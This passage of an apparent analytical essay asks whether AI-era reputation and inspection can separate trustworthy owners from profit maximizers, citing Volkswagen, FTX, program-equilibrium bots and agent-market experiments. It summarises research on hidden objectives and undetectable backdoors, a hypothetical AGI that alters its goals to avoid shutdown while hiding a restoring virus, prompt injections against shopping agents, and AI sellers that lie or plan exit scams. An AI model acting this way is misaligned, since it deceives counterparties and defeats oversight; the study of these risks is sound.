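A seller with a million customers would quickly reach even 18,000 deals, if someone collected all the complaints, but an owner that makes one major decision about public safety each year would need 18,000 years. The proof also doesn't apply if customers can see exactly what the seller did. Cheating once would then ruin its reputation, so it could have good reason to stay honest permanently, without customers ever finding out what it is really like.

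New uncertainty about a seller can also help an imitator keep its reputation. When a company changes its managers or owners, people have to start learning about it again, and they may blame an old pattern of complaints on the previous management.

### Good ratings and bad conduct

Agencies that rate companies' social and environmental conduct could make trustworthiness harder to fake by collecting evidence that no single customer has. But they often rate the same company differently. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six leading agencies and found that the correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. At 0.54, one agency's ratings account for only about 29% of the variation in another's, while credit rating agencies agree far more closely.

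More than half of the disagreement among rating agencies came from measuring the same thing in different ways. For example, one agency might judge a company's labor practices by its staff turnover, and another by the number of lawsuits against it. Most of the rest came from agencies covering different topics. A growth maximizer can exploit both by improving whichever figures are cheapest to improve, then advertising its most flattering rating.

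Volkswagen shows how badly a sustainability rating can fail. In September 2015, it had just been named the most sustainable car company in the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices when US regulators announced that it had cheated on emissions tests. Software in its diesel cars detected laboratory test conditions and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

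Volkswagen could fake clean emissions cheaply until someone changed the test, because programming a car to recognize a test costs almost nothing per car. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit that hoped to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure exhaust while driving on ordinary roads. The software was useless against these measurements because it only hid emissions during tests it recognized.

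The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, or roughly €2,700 for each car. Even so, the fraud may have looked sensible beforehand. If honest compliance would have cost €300 a car, cheating had the lower expected cost for any manager who thought the chance of exposure was below 11%.

Exposure seems more likely than that overall, though far from certain. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. It compares the usual number of frauds detected with the number found among Arthur Andersen's former clients, which came under unusually close examination after the accounting firm collapsed in 2002. A one-in-three chance of losing €2,700 is an expected loss of €900, which outweighs a saving of €300 but would not deter a company that expected to save €1,000.

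FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had a reputation for generosity as well as competence. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he was getting rich to give his money away, and the FTX Future Fund had committed about $160 million to charitable projects. Investors valued the company at $32 billion in January 2022. It collapsed that November with around $8 billion of its customers' money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

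The fund's commitments came to 2% of the missing money. If Bankman-Fried was only pretending to be generous, the pretense was cheap, and prosecutors said that some of the giving came out of customers' deposits. But he may have sincerely wanted to help strangers and thought that this justified gambling with other people's savings. Either way, FTX's customers lost their money. They needed to know whether their deposits were still there, which they could have learned from an independent check of the accounts but not from his donations.

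### Promises made by AI developers

Most of the evidence about AI developers concerns voluntary commitments, some of which would be much harder for a growth maximizer to copy than others. In 2023, leading developers made eight commitments to the White House, including to test their models, share information about risks and protect the files that contain a model's trained parameters. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was just over half. On protecting the model files, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

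A zero doesn't prove that a company broke the promise, since some companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe. But outsiders couldn't tell whether it had. A maximizer could have signed all eight commitments, kept the ones that were easy or visible, and ignored the rest without standing out.

A growth maximizer can also easily copy a promise that would take a lot of resources to keep, if nobody checks whether it is kept. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. A maximizer would have had to give up a lot of computing power to keep this promise, but the promise covered four years and outsiders could not see who was using the company's chips. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI had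 repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team. The promise may have helped OpenAI recruit researchers for almost a year, although those researchers learned before outsiders did that it wasn't being kept.

Anthropic's best-known promise, made in 2023, was to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. The promise required no sacrifice when Anthropic made it, because that had not happened yet. The company dropped it from the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

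Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It also said governments had been slow to act and a company could not provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. The new policy replaced the promise with published plans and regular reports on risk.

These reasons make sense for a benign owner. If pausing alone would only let a careless rival take the market, keeping the promise might hurt the people it was meant to protect. But a growth maximizer would also have made the promise while it required no sacrifice and withdrawn it when it might soon require one, and could have given the same reasons. So outsiders can't tell from the change which kind of owner Anthropic is, but they now have reason to discount the next promise of this type, whoever makes it.

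Later that week, Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions on military use, which is better evidence. The refusal put several billion dollars of revenue at risk, and most maximizers would have accepted the government's terms. This evidence is still not conclusive, because a maximizer might have expected refusing to attract enough customers and researchers to make up for the loss.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators who would work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Altman could match the announcement easily, which suggests that the announcement alone doesn't distinguish a trustworthy company from one faking trustworthiness.

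The evaluators' work could be much harder to copy. A developer with nothing to hide loses little by letting them in, apart from some staff time and the risk of leaks. A maximizer also loses whatever it was earning from conduct they would expose. Spence's condition requires this kind of unequal cost, but whether it exists depends on the evaluators' access and independence. If the company chooses what they see, approves what they publish or can replace them over their findings, a maximizer can admit them and lose almost nothing. If they can read internal messages, watch training as it happens and publish without permission, a maximizer would probably have to give up most of the conduct it wanted to hide.

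### Will AI make it cheaper to deceive or to detect?

AI has made persuasion cheaper. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Additional training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A growth maximizer could use such a model to write a different reassuring letter to every lender, customer and official it deals with.

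People were never good at catching lies by listening. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from more than 24,000 people and found that they correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. AI therefore can't make this kind of detection much worse.

AI could do much more to improve detection that relies on records and measurements, because a persuasive letter doesn't change a vehicle's emissions or an account balance. AI systems can compare thousands of invoices with deliveries, or collect the scattered complaints that would expose an imitator after 1,200 deals. Counterparties could also use AI to inspect an owner's AI systems directly.

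The earlier table of maximizers suggests that better detection could change the result more than cheaper pretense could. The most successful imitator earned a premium of 2.5 points a year and spent 0.2 points to earn it. If AI eliminated that expense, the imitator would gain only another 0.2 points. If AI helped counterparties see through enough of the pretense to cut the premium to 1 point, the imitator would lose 1.5 points. Better persuasion could also raise the premium, but only among counterparties who still relied on what the owner told them.

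But the maximizer will also use AI to avoid detection. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes an arms race between people's ability to recognize cheats and cheats' ability to manipulate them. Both sides may have to keep investing just to stay level, but one could also pull ahead. People should invest more in scrutiny when cheats can do them more harm, and cheats should invest more in manipulation when they gain more from cheating.

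Volkswagen's software checked for a few simple signs of a test, such as wheels that turned while the steering wheel stayed still. An AI system that handled all of an owner's business could check for thousands of signs, and learn which customers ask questions, which inspectors return and which victims never complain. It could then treat everyone honestly except the people least likely to be believed. The evidence of its dishonesty would be in the experiences of people nobody had thought to ask.

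## What is reputation worth when AI systems can inspect each other?

An AI agent that obeys its owner will pay extra for a trustworthy partner only if that serves the owner. Some shoppers bought Fair Trade coffee because they wanted to help farmers, but an agent buying coffee for a hotel chain would choose it only if the owner had asked it to or if the label helped attract guests. Almost any owner wants protection against cheats, however, and an AI agent may be able to get it by examining the other party's AI system.

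Better inspection both helps and hurts benign owners. It exposes maximizers that only pretend to be trustworthy, so those maximizers earn a smaller premium. But it also lets a maximizer prove that it will keep a particular promise, and a partner who has that proof doesn't need to care about the maximizer's character.

Suppose again that a benign owner earns a trust premium of 3 points a year and has a values cost of 1 point a year. Inspection makes pretending useless, so a maximizer earns only the part of the premium it can get by proving that it will keep its promises. Keeping them costs it 0.3 points a year.

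| Premium the maximizer can get by proof | Maximizer's net gain | Benign owner's net gain | Benign owner's relative wealth after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 2 | × 3.7 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2 | × 1.3 |
| 2.8 | 2.5 | 2 | × 0.61 |

When a maximizer could fool nearly everyone, the benign owner's relative wealth fell to 0.74 of its starting level. With inspection, it ends higher than that in the top two rows and lower in the bottom one. Competition might also remove the provable part of the premium, since buyers needn't pay a seller to resist a temptation that the proof has ruled out. Both owners would then lose the same amount, and the last column wouldn't change. So the benign owner's position depends on how much an owner can prove of what partners want.

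### Programs that read each other

Suppose two agents face a prisoner's dilemma only once. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. With no future dealings to protect, both would normally defect.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed that the agents can cooperate anyway if they are programs that read each other's code. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Each owner submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

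If both owners submit this program, their agents cooperate without a court, a shared history or any goodwill, and each owner gets 2. If one owner submits anything else, the texts don't match, so the other program defects and the owner who deviated gets at most 1. Neither owner can gain by switching programs, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a *program equilibrium*.

But inspection doesn't make the deal fair. Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each party at least what it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. That minimum is 1 here. One program could always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, which gives the first owner 1.2 and the second 2.4. The first owner still has no reason to back out, because it would then get only 1. A partner might therefore prefer an owner who wouldn't push for the larger share, so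 a reputation for fairness could keep some of its value even when nobody can cheat.

The exact-copy rule is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one of two identical programs would make them defect against each other, even though comments don't affect what a program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of such programs to an all-out war between cliques. An owner could give its agent a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to check each one in advance.

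### Cooperating with an unfamiliar program

An agent could instead run the other program to see what it does. But if the other program does the same, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither reaches a decision.

Barasz and colleagues avoid this with a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

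It is less obvious what two FairBots will do when they meet. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so it seems equally consistent for both to cooperate or both to defect. A 1955 result in logic, Löb's theorem, settles the matter. If a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. The argument for two FairBots has four steps:

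1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second one does.
2. The second FairBot cooperates if A is provable, and the first cooperates if B is provable.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, both cooperate, and "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore provable. Each FairBot can find a proof that the other will cooperate, so both do.

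Getting from a proof to actual cooperation also requires assuming that whatever the system proves is true. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states this assumption explicitly in its version of the argument. But Barasz and colleagues show that the two programs don't need to have the same text, and can use different programming languages and even different proof systems. A FairBot that searches only for proofs below a certain length will still cooperate with its copy if the limit is high enough.

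Conitzer describes a simpler program by his colleague Caspar Oesterheld, which needs no proofs. With a small probability it cooperates, and otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that choice. If that probability is 5%, two such programs simulate each other for about 20 levels on average before one of them cooperates without simulating further. Each level above then copies that choice, so both cooperate. An opponent that always defects gets 3 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.1, much less than the 2 it could have had by cooperating.

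*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs which only simulate each other, rather than read each other's code, can't sustain all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers. A program that could tell a simulation from an actual deal might also cooperate in the simulation and defect in the deal, much as Volkswagen's software fully controlled emissions only during tests.

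### What a growth maximizer would submit

A maximizer can submit FairBot too. A partner who reads the code can see that the maximizer will cooperate, and has no reason to offer it worse terms than they would offer a benign owner.

A maximizer would do even better with PrudentBot, another program from Barasz and colleagues. They thought FairBot wasted an opportunity by cooperating with programs that always cooperate, since it could have defected and got 3 instead of 2. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

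An agent that always cooperated would get 0 against PrudentBot, so a benign owner has to make its agent's cooperation conditional. The agent will then behave much like a maximizer's agent in deals with other agents.

People who can't read code would be worse off, because they can't make their choice depend on what the program will do. They have to either cooperate or defect regardless, and PrudentBot defects in both cases. Barasz and colleagues defend taking advantage of unconditional cooperators by comparing them to a cold virus. A virus that could have made you much sicker but didn't has technically cooperated with you, yet nobody thinks you should repay it by infecting your friends. But the same rule would treat a trusting customer like the virus. People could get their own AI systems to read the code, but anyone who couldn't would have to rely on the law or on the program's owner caring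 about them.

### Inspecting goals instead of promises

A program written for one deal shows only how the agent will behave in that deal. A partner who could see the agent's goals would also learn what it would do in situations that no promise covers, such as when the seller could switch a hospital to a cheaper scan reader that misses more cancers.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, studied what happens when people can see each other's preferences. In their model, people meet at random and play a game. Each person acts on their own preferences, but how fast those preferences spread depends only on the material payoffs to the people who hold them.

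Suppose everyone defects in the same prisoner's dilemma and gets 1. Newcomers then arrive and make up 1% of the population. They like to cooperate with each other but defect against everyone else. If preferences are visible, a newcomer gets 1 from most people and 2 from another newcomer, an average of 1.01, so the newcomers spread. If preferences are hidden, newcomers can't recognize each other. Those who cooperate with everyone average 0.02, while the defectors average 1.02, so the newcomers die out.

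Dekel and colleagues prove a more general version of this. When preferences are visible, an outcome can last only if it is efficient, meaning the players couldn't all do better by behaving differently. When preferences are hidden, only outcomes that fit ordinary self-interest can last. These conclusions mostly hold when players see preferences almost perfectly or hardly at all, but in some games even a slight chance of seeing them can destabilize an inefficient outcome.

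Mutual inspection favors benign owners over maximizers only if maximizers can't bind themselves. In a single deal, partners who could see that an owner cared only about growth would expect it to defect and would defect too. Its payoff would be 1, while owners known to value cooperation would get 2. But if the maximizer can also bind itself by submitting FairBot, it gets 2 as well.

Efficiency also measures only the players' payoffs. Two companies that helped each other dump waste near a village could have an efficient arrangement, because the villagers aren't players. The successful newcomers in the example like cooperating with their own kind and defect against everyone else, so they don't care about people in general.

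### Changing goals to win trust

Goals may be easier to change in an AI system than in a person. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose only goal is to make paperclips. This AGI has a goal of its own, unlike the obedient agents discussed so far.

The AGI realizes that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was safe, and they would know this. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what its programmers want. Later it adds human flourishing, because people it didn't care about would have good reason to fear it. It expects these changes to lead to more paperclips than keeping its old goals and being shut down.

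Miller and colleagues give three conditions for an AGI to change its own goals like this. It must expect the change to serve its old goals, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to see its goals at least in part. An AGI that is already far more powerful than everyone else fails the second condition and keeps its original goals.

They also describe an alliance between a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer, in which both switch to valuing the two products equally. Suppose each could make 100 units alone, but together they can make 250. If they split production evenly, they make 125 of each product, so both do better even by their original goals.

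An AGI's ability to rewrite its goals also makes its reputation less valuable. It could break a promise, visibly rewrite its goals to rule out doing so again, and win back its partners' trust. It therefore has less to lose from cheating, so its partners should put less weight on its record.

An AGI would gain even more by only pretending to change. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might hide a virus that later restored its old goals. Until then, the AGI would sincerely hold the new goals, so it wouldn't want to change back and would search itself for such a virus. Its partners would still have to worry that it might miss the virus.

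If the change is real and permanent, the AGI is no longer a maximizer, and its values put it at a competitive disadvantage, as they do any benign owner. That would be a remarkable success for trust, since the maximizer would have become benign in order to compete. But the AGI adopts only the concerns that others reward, so it has no reason to start caring about people whose trust is worth nothing to it.

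In the paper's most competitive scenario, many AGIs with the same technology struggle to survive, and each can gain a small advantage by giving up a little more of what it originally wanted. They end up with nearly the same goals, which serve almost entirely to make them attractive allies and dangerous enemies. The original AGI keeps only a small interest in paperclips. An AGI that originally cared about people would face the same pressure to stop caring, unless the other AGIs valued that concern for people. The AGIs could agree to limit how much of their original goals they give up, but each would be tempted to cheat.

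### Which program is really running?

Barasz and colleagues warn that it is artificial to assume that agents can exchange source code with perfect reliability. An owner could show its partner the code of an honest agent and then run a different agent.

Customers of AI services already have this problem. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the output of commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with that of the models Meta had published. For 11 of the 31 services, the difference was too large to be due to chance. The companies may only have compressed the models to save money, but their customers had no easy way to know.

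One solution is a processor that uses a secret key sealed inside the chip to sign a statement of what it is running. Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted such keys from Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000 (*Breaking Trusted Execution Environments via DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). The attack requires physical access to the computer, which the owner that partners need to check has if it runs its own data center.

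Cryptography may offer an alternative to relying on the chip. A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that an answer came from a particular AI model without revealing the model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) produced a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That would be fast enough for a merger, but not for agents that make thousands of small deals an hour.

Even a partner who knows which AI system is running may not be able to tell what it will do. FairBot is a few lines long, while a modern AI system consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model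 messages, failed. An owner with something to hide would let its partners send messages to its system but not examine its parameters or training data.

Full access may not be enough either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a model can give it a hidden trigger that changes its behavior. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical amount of testing will reveal the trigger. For some simple types of model, it stays hidden even from someone who can read all the parameters. The paperclip maker's virus therefore has some basis in real research.

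An owner could also let partners inspect an honest AI system and use another one elsewhere for whatever it wants to hide. States would have the same problem if they agreed to limit AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance when a project uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programs. A cheat would have to defeat every method in use, but much of the equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to fool it. The methods that rely on people are available now, but they would lose much of their value if obedient AI systems replaced the staff who might report violations.

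### Secrets and the pressure to disclose

Honest owners have secrets too, such as customers' data, trade secrets or the weak points in their defenses. Miller and colleagues give the example of an AGI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it faces.

Suppose the AGI loses 100 if the attacker destroys the castle and 10 if it raids the fields. If everyone knows the AGI can lie, the attacker ignores what it says and raids the fields, so the AGI always loses 10. If everyone knows it can't lie, it will say so when the castle is strong, so silence reveals a weak one. It then loses nothing when the castle is strong, which is half the time, and 100 when it is weak, for an average of 50. Its average loss is five times as large because an agent known to be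 honest can't keep the castle's weakness secret.

Owners may not really be free to refuse inspection, though. Miller and colleagues compare accepting it to casting a spell that forces you to tell the truth on a first date or at your trial. If everyone knew you could cast the spell, they would hold it against you if you didn't. Once some owners accept inspection, partners will start to suspect those who refuse, including benign owners with innocent secrets.

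Owners could limit what they reveal by agreeing on an inspection program that reads both AI systems' code and reports only the systems' goals. Both owners would have to trust the program, but it could be much simpler than the systems it examined, and many owners could share the work of checking it.

They could also commit in stages, so that neither has to take the whole risk of going first. In Conitzer's example, which uses the same payoffs as before, one agent publishes a line of code that makes it cooperate with 40% probability. The other adds a similar line, and they keep taking turns until both are almost certain to cooperate. If the second agent defects instead of adding its first line, it gets 3 with 40% probability and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.8. If it continues, it can get almost 2.

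### An obedient agent can get new orders

All of these methods examine the AI system, but a partner also needs to know what its owner will do. The more obedient the system is, the less its goals reveal about how it will behave. Inspecting a perfectly obedient system shows only that its goal is to do whatever its owner wants. Such a system could deal honestly one day and cheat the next because its owner had changed its instructions, with no change to its code.

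To guarantee a promise, the owner has to give up control of the agent for as long as the promise lasts. The owner could put the agent on a third party's computers, along with enough money to keep the promise, and hand over the only means of changing its instructions. This would work well for a narrow promise, such as repaying a loan. A promise to support people for decades after they lose their jobs would be much harder to guarantee, because the agent would need control of a large part of the owner's wealth and broad discretion over how to spend it.

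A long-term promise also has to hold when the software changes. A proof about one program doesn't apply to its replacement, so someone has to check that each new version is still bound by the promise. Suppose the owner replaces the agent every six months, and each replacement has a 2% chance of losing the commitment without anyone noticing. After ten years, the chance that the commitment is still in force is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

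A benign owner could still help partners recognize it by locking irreversible commitments into its AI systems, because a maximizer would lose more by ruling out harmful conduct. This difference grows as the lock covers more situations. But a broad lock is risky for a benign owner too. If Anthropic had locked its promise to pause into its systems in 2023, it couldn't have changed course in 2026, even if it was right that pausing alone could make the world less safe.

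## How do today's AI agents respond to signs of trustworthiness?

Today's AI shopping agents mostly judge a seller as a person would, by its ratings, badges and descriptions. Experiments show that agents will pay more because of these signs. There is much less evidence that agents can tell true signs from false ones, and without that ability they can't protect a benign owner from imitators. If agents pay 20% more to any seller that calls itself trustworthy, a growth maximizer can earn the extra 20% by adding a sentence to its website.

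### What agents pay for a good reputation

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested three AI models in a mock online shop. Each model had to choose a good product for a typical person from eight similar ones, such as fitness watches or staplers. For each of eight kinds of product, the researchers made 500 versions of the page, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Based on their estimates, the table shows how much a seller could raise its price without losing sales if one thing about its listing improved.

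| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets an "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Number of reviews doubles | 19% | 37% | 17% |
| Moves from the bottom row to the top row | 113% | 91% | 17% |

The "Overall Pick" badge, the shop's own endorsement, raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" label lowered the chance to 8% or 9%, so the agents gave more credit to the shop's opinion than to paid promotion.

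But the researchers had assigned the badges and ratings at random, so they were unrelated to a product's quality or a seller's honesty. The agents couldn't know this, and relying on such signs may be sensible in a real shop. The experiment shows that agents notice signs of trustworthiness and pay for them, but it can't show whether they recognize trustworthy sellers. Claude and GPT-4.1 also gave more weight to the top row than to the badge, and sellers can often buy a good position by advertising.

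Sellers can also gain a lot from better wording. Allouah and colleagues asked an AI system to rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but one raised market share by 23.6 points.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much agents would pay for claims that sellers can write themselves. They showed AI models two equally good products, either headphones or coffee machines, and added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the models recommended it only half the time. That increase measures what the sentence is worth to the seller.

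Six of the sentences differed widely in strength, although each drew at least 95% of the choices when prices were equal. The price increases that canceled out their effects ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. For comparison, people paid about 8% more to an experienced eBay postcard seller who had earned more than 2,000 good ratings than to a newcomer. A growth maximizer, by contrast, can write "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" for free, whether or not it is true.

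Buecheler and colleagues point out that a shopper can reasonably treat popularity as evidence of quality. But one of the largest premiums came from wording that added no information. The models accepted a higher price for a product whose description included "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" than for one whose description included "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", although the return rate is the same.

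The premiums are much smaller than those in the mock shop, probably because a price difference is easy to notice when two nearly identical products are side by side. If so, agents that compare sellers carefully may pay less for a reputation than the first experiment suggests.

### Can agents tell true signs from false ones?

Microsoft researchers tested agents against dishonest businesses in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market where customers' agents looked for restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses falsely claimed awards, invented customer reviews or warned of food poisoning at their competitors. Others hid commands in their descriptions, telling customers' agents to ignore every other business.

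The stronger models mostly resisted the tricks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of them, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually gave the dishonest business less than one of three possible payments. But hidden commands often led GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send it all their payments. Fake awards and reviews also worked well on the two smaller models.

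This experiment doesn't show whether agents can recognize real awards, because all the awards in it were fake. An agent could do perfectly by ignoring awards altogether, but it would then give an honest restaurant no premium for a real one. To test whether agents can tell real awards from fake ones, the researchers would have had to include some businesses with real awards and let the agents check them.

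Every model, including the stronger ones, strongly favored whichever business made the first offer. The first offer won 60% to 100% of the time, and Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. This weakness might matter more than any false claim. A benign owner whose agent took longer to check that an offer suited the customer could lose most of its sales to a faster rival.

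Agents can also miss a sign of trustworthiness that is hard to fake, such as a price list that gives the seller no reason to cheat. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) had GPT-5.1 play both buyers and experts in a market that resembles car repair. Half the buyers have a small problem and half have a big one, but only the expert can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both kinds. A buyer whose problem is fixed gains 10 minus the price.

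Suppose buyers can see which treatment they received, and one expert charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. That expert makes a profit of 1 either way, so has no reason to choose the wrong treatment. A second expert charges 3 and 6 but makes nothing on the expensive treatment, so a selfish expert at those prices would give everyone the cheap one. Buyers would gain 5 on average from the first expert and only 2 from the second, even though the second looks like a better offer.

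Erlei and Meub found that GPT-5.1 buyers responded to how high prices were rather than to the incentives those prices gave experts, so they would probably have chosen the second expert. The model had correctly answered questions about the rules before it played, so a simple misunderstanding of them doesn't explain the mistake.

Agents did better when they could read a partner's program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave AI models 239 human-written programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive names, and still right 84% of the time when they scrambled almost every name in the code.

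Accuracy of 88% might be enough to make inspection useful. In Frank's model, checking a partner's character was worthwhile unless more than 36% of cheats could pass the check. But nobody had written these programs to fool an AI reader, and a program that started cheating in round 11 would have counted as cooperative. The programs were also short pieces of code, which are much easier to read than a whole AI model.

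### Reputation among AI sellers

When an AI agent sells for a benign owner, the owner's reputation depends on whether the agent does what the owner wants. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had AI merchants write product listings and compete for sales. The researchers told the merchants to be honest, but under competitive pressure the merchants still invented product features in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. Until AI agents are intent-aligned and follow their owners' instructions to be honest, a benign owner could get a bad reputation for lies it told its agent not to tell.

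Yang and colleagues also designed a rating system for shops that can't check whether a product is really waterproof or organic. It lowers a seller's rating when complaints exceed the rate of mistaken complaints against honest sellers, about 7.5% in their setup. The same excess lowers a top-rated seller's rating 4.6 times as much as a bottom-rated seller's, because buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully. The merchants invented far fewer features once lying reduced their sales, but they needed a reminder to reconsider their behavior whenever their rating fell. Explaining the rating system in advance didn't lead to the same self-correction.

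Merchants that lie when there is no penalty and stop when lying loses them sales are behaving like growth maximizers. Yang and colleagues consider this an advantage, because honesty that comes from self-interest may be more reliable than obedience to an instruction. But it means a good rating is weak evidence of what the merchant's owner cares about.

AI sellers may also know the weaknesses of reputation systems. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o agents trade with each other over several rounds. A seller that described its products honestly made a profit of 4 on a high-quality product and 1 on a low-quality one, but it made 6 if it sold a low-quality product as high-quality. Buyers could leave a good or bad rating.

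When the researchers asked the sellers about their plans, every seller intended to take advantage of the last rounds, when a bad rating would no longer matter. About 63% planned to leave after getting a bad reputation and return under a new identity. The sellers passed off a low-quality product as a better one in about 13% of sales, which is less cheating than these plans might suggest.

Lei and colleagues then let sellers back up their claims with a deposit. A seller who claimed high quality could stake 8, and a buyer who proved the claim false would receive the deposit minus a fee of 1. A seller caught cheating would lose 2 instead of making 6. If buyers challenged more than a quarter of false claims, selling high-quality products honestly would be more profitable than cheating.

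| Average of five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sales of falsely described products | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

Deposits made both sides better off, but the sellers who gained were trying to maximize their profits. A growth maximizer can stake the same deposit as a benign owner and earn the same trust. This fits the theory that proof of a particular promise makes the seller's character matter less. Deposits also had little effect on cheating when sellers were told that a price war was squeezing their profits.

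The plan to return under a new identity could be a serious problem for any reputation system. In *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), a theoretical model of markets where agents can easily change names, a good reputation both discourages cheating and makes it more tempting, because customers entrust more money to an agent with a good record. In simplified form, an agent will cheat if

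amount it can steal > value of its old reputation − value of a new identity + cost of switching + any deposit it would lose.

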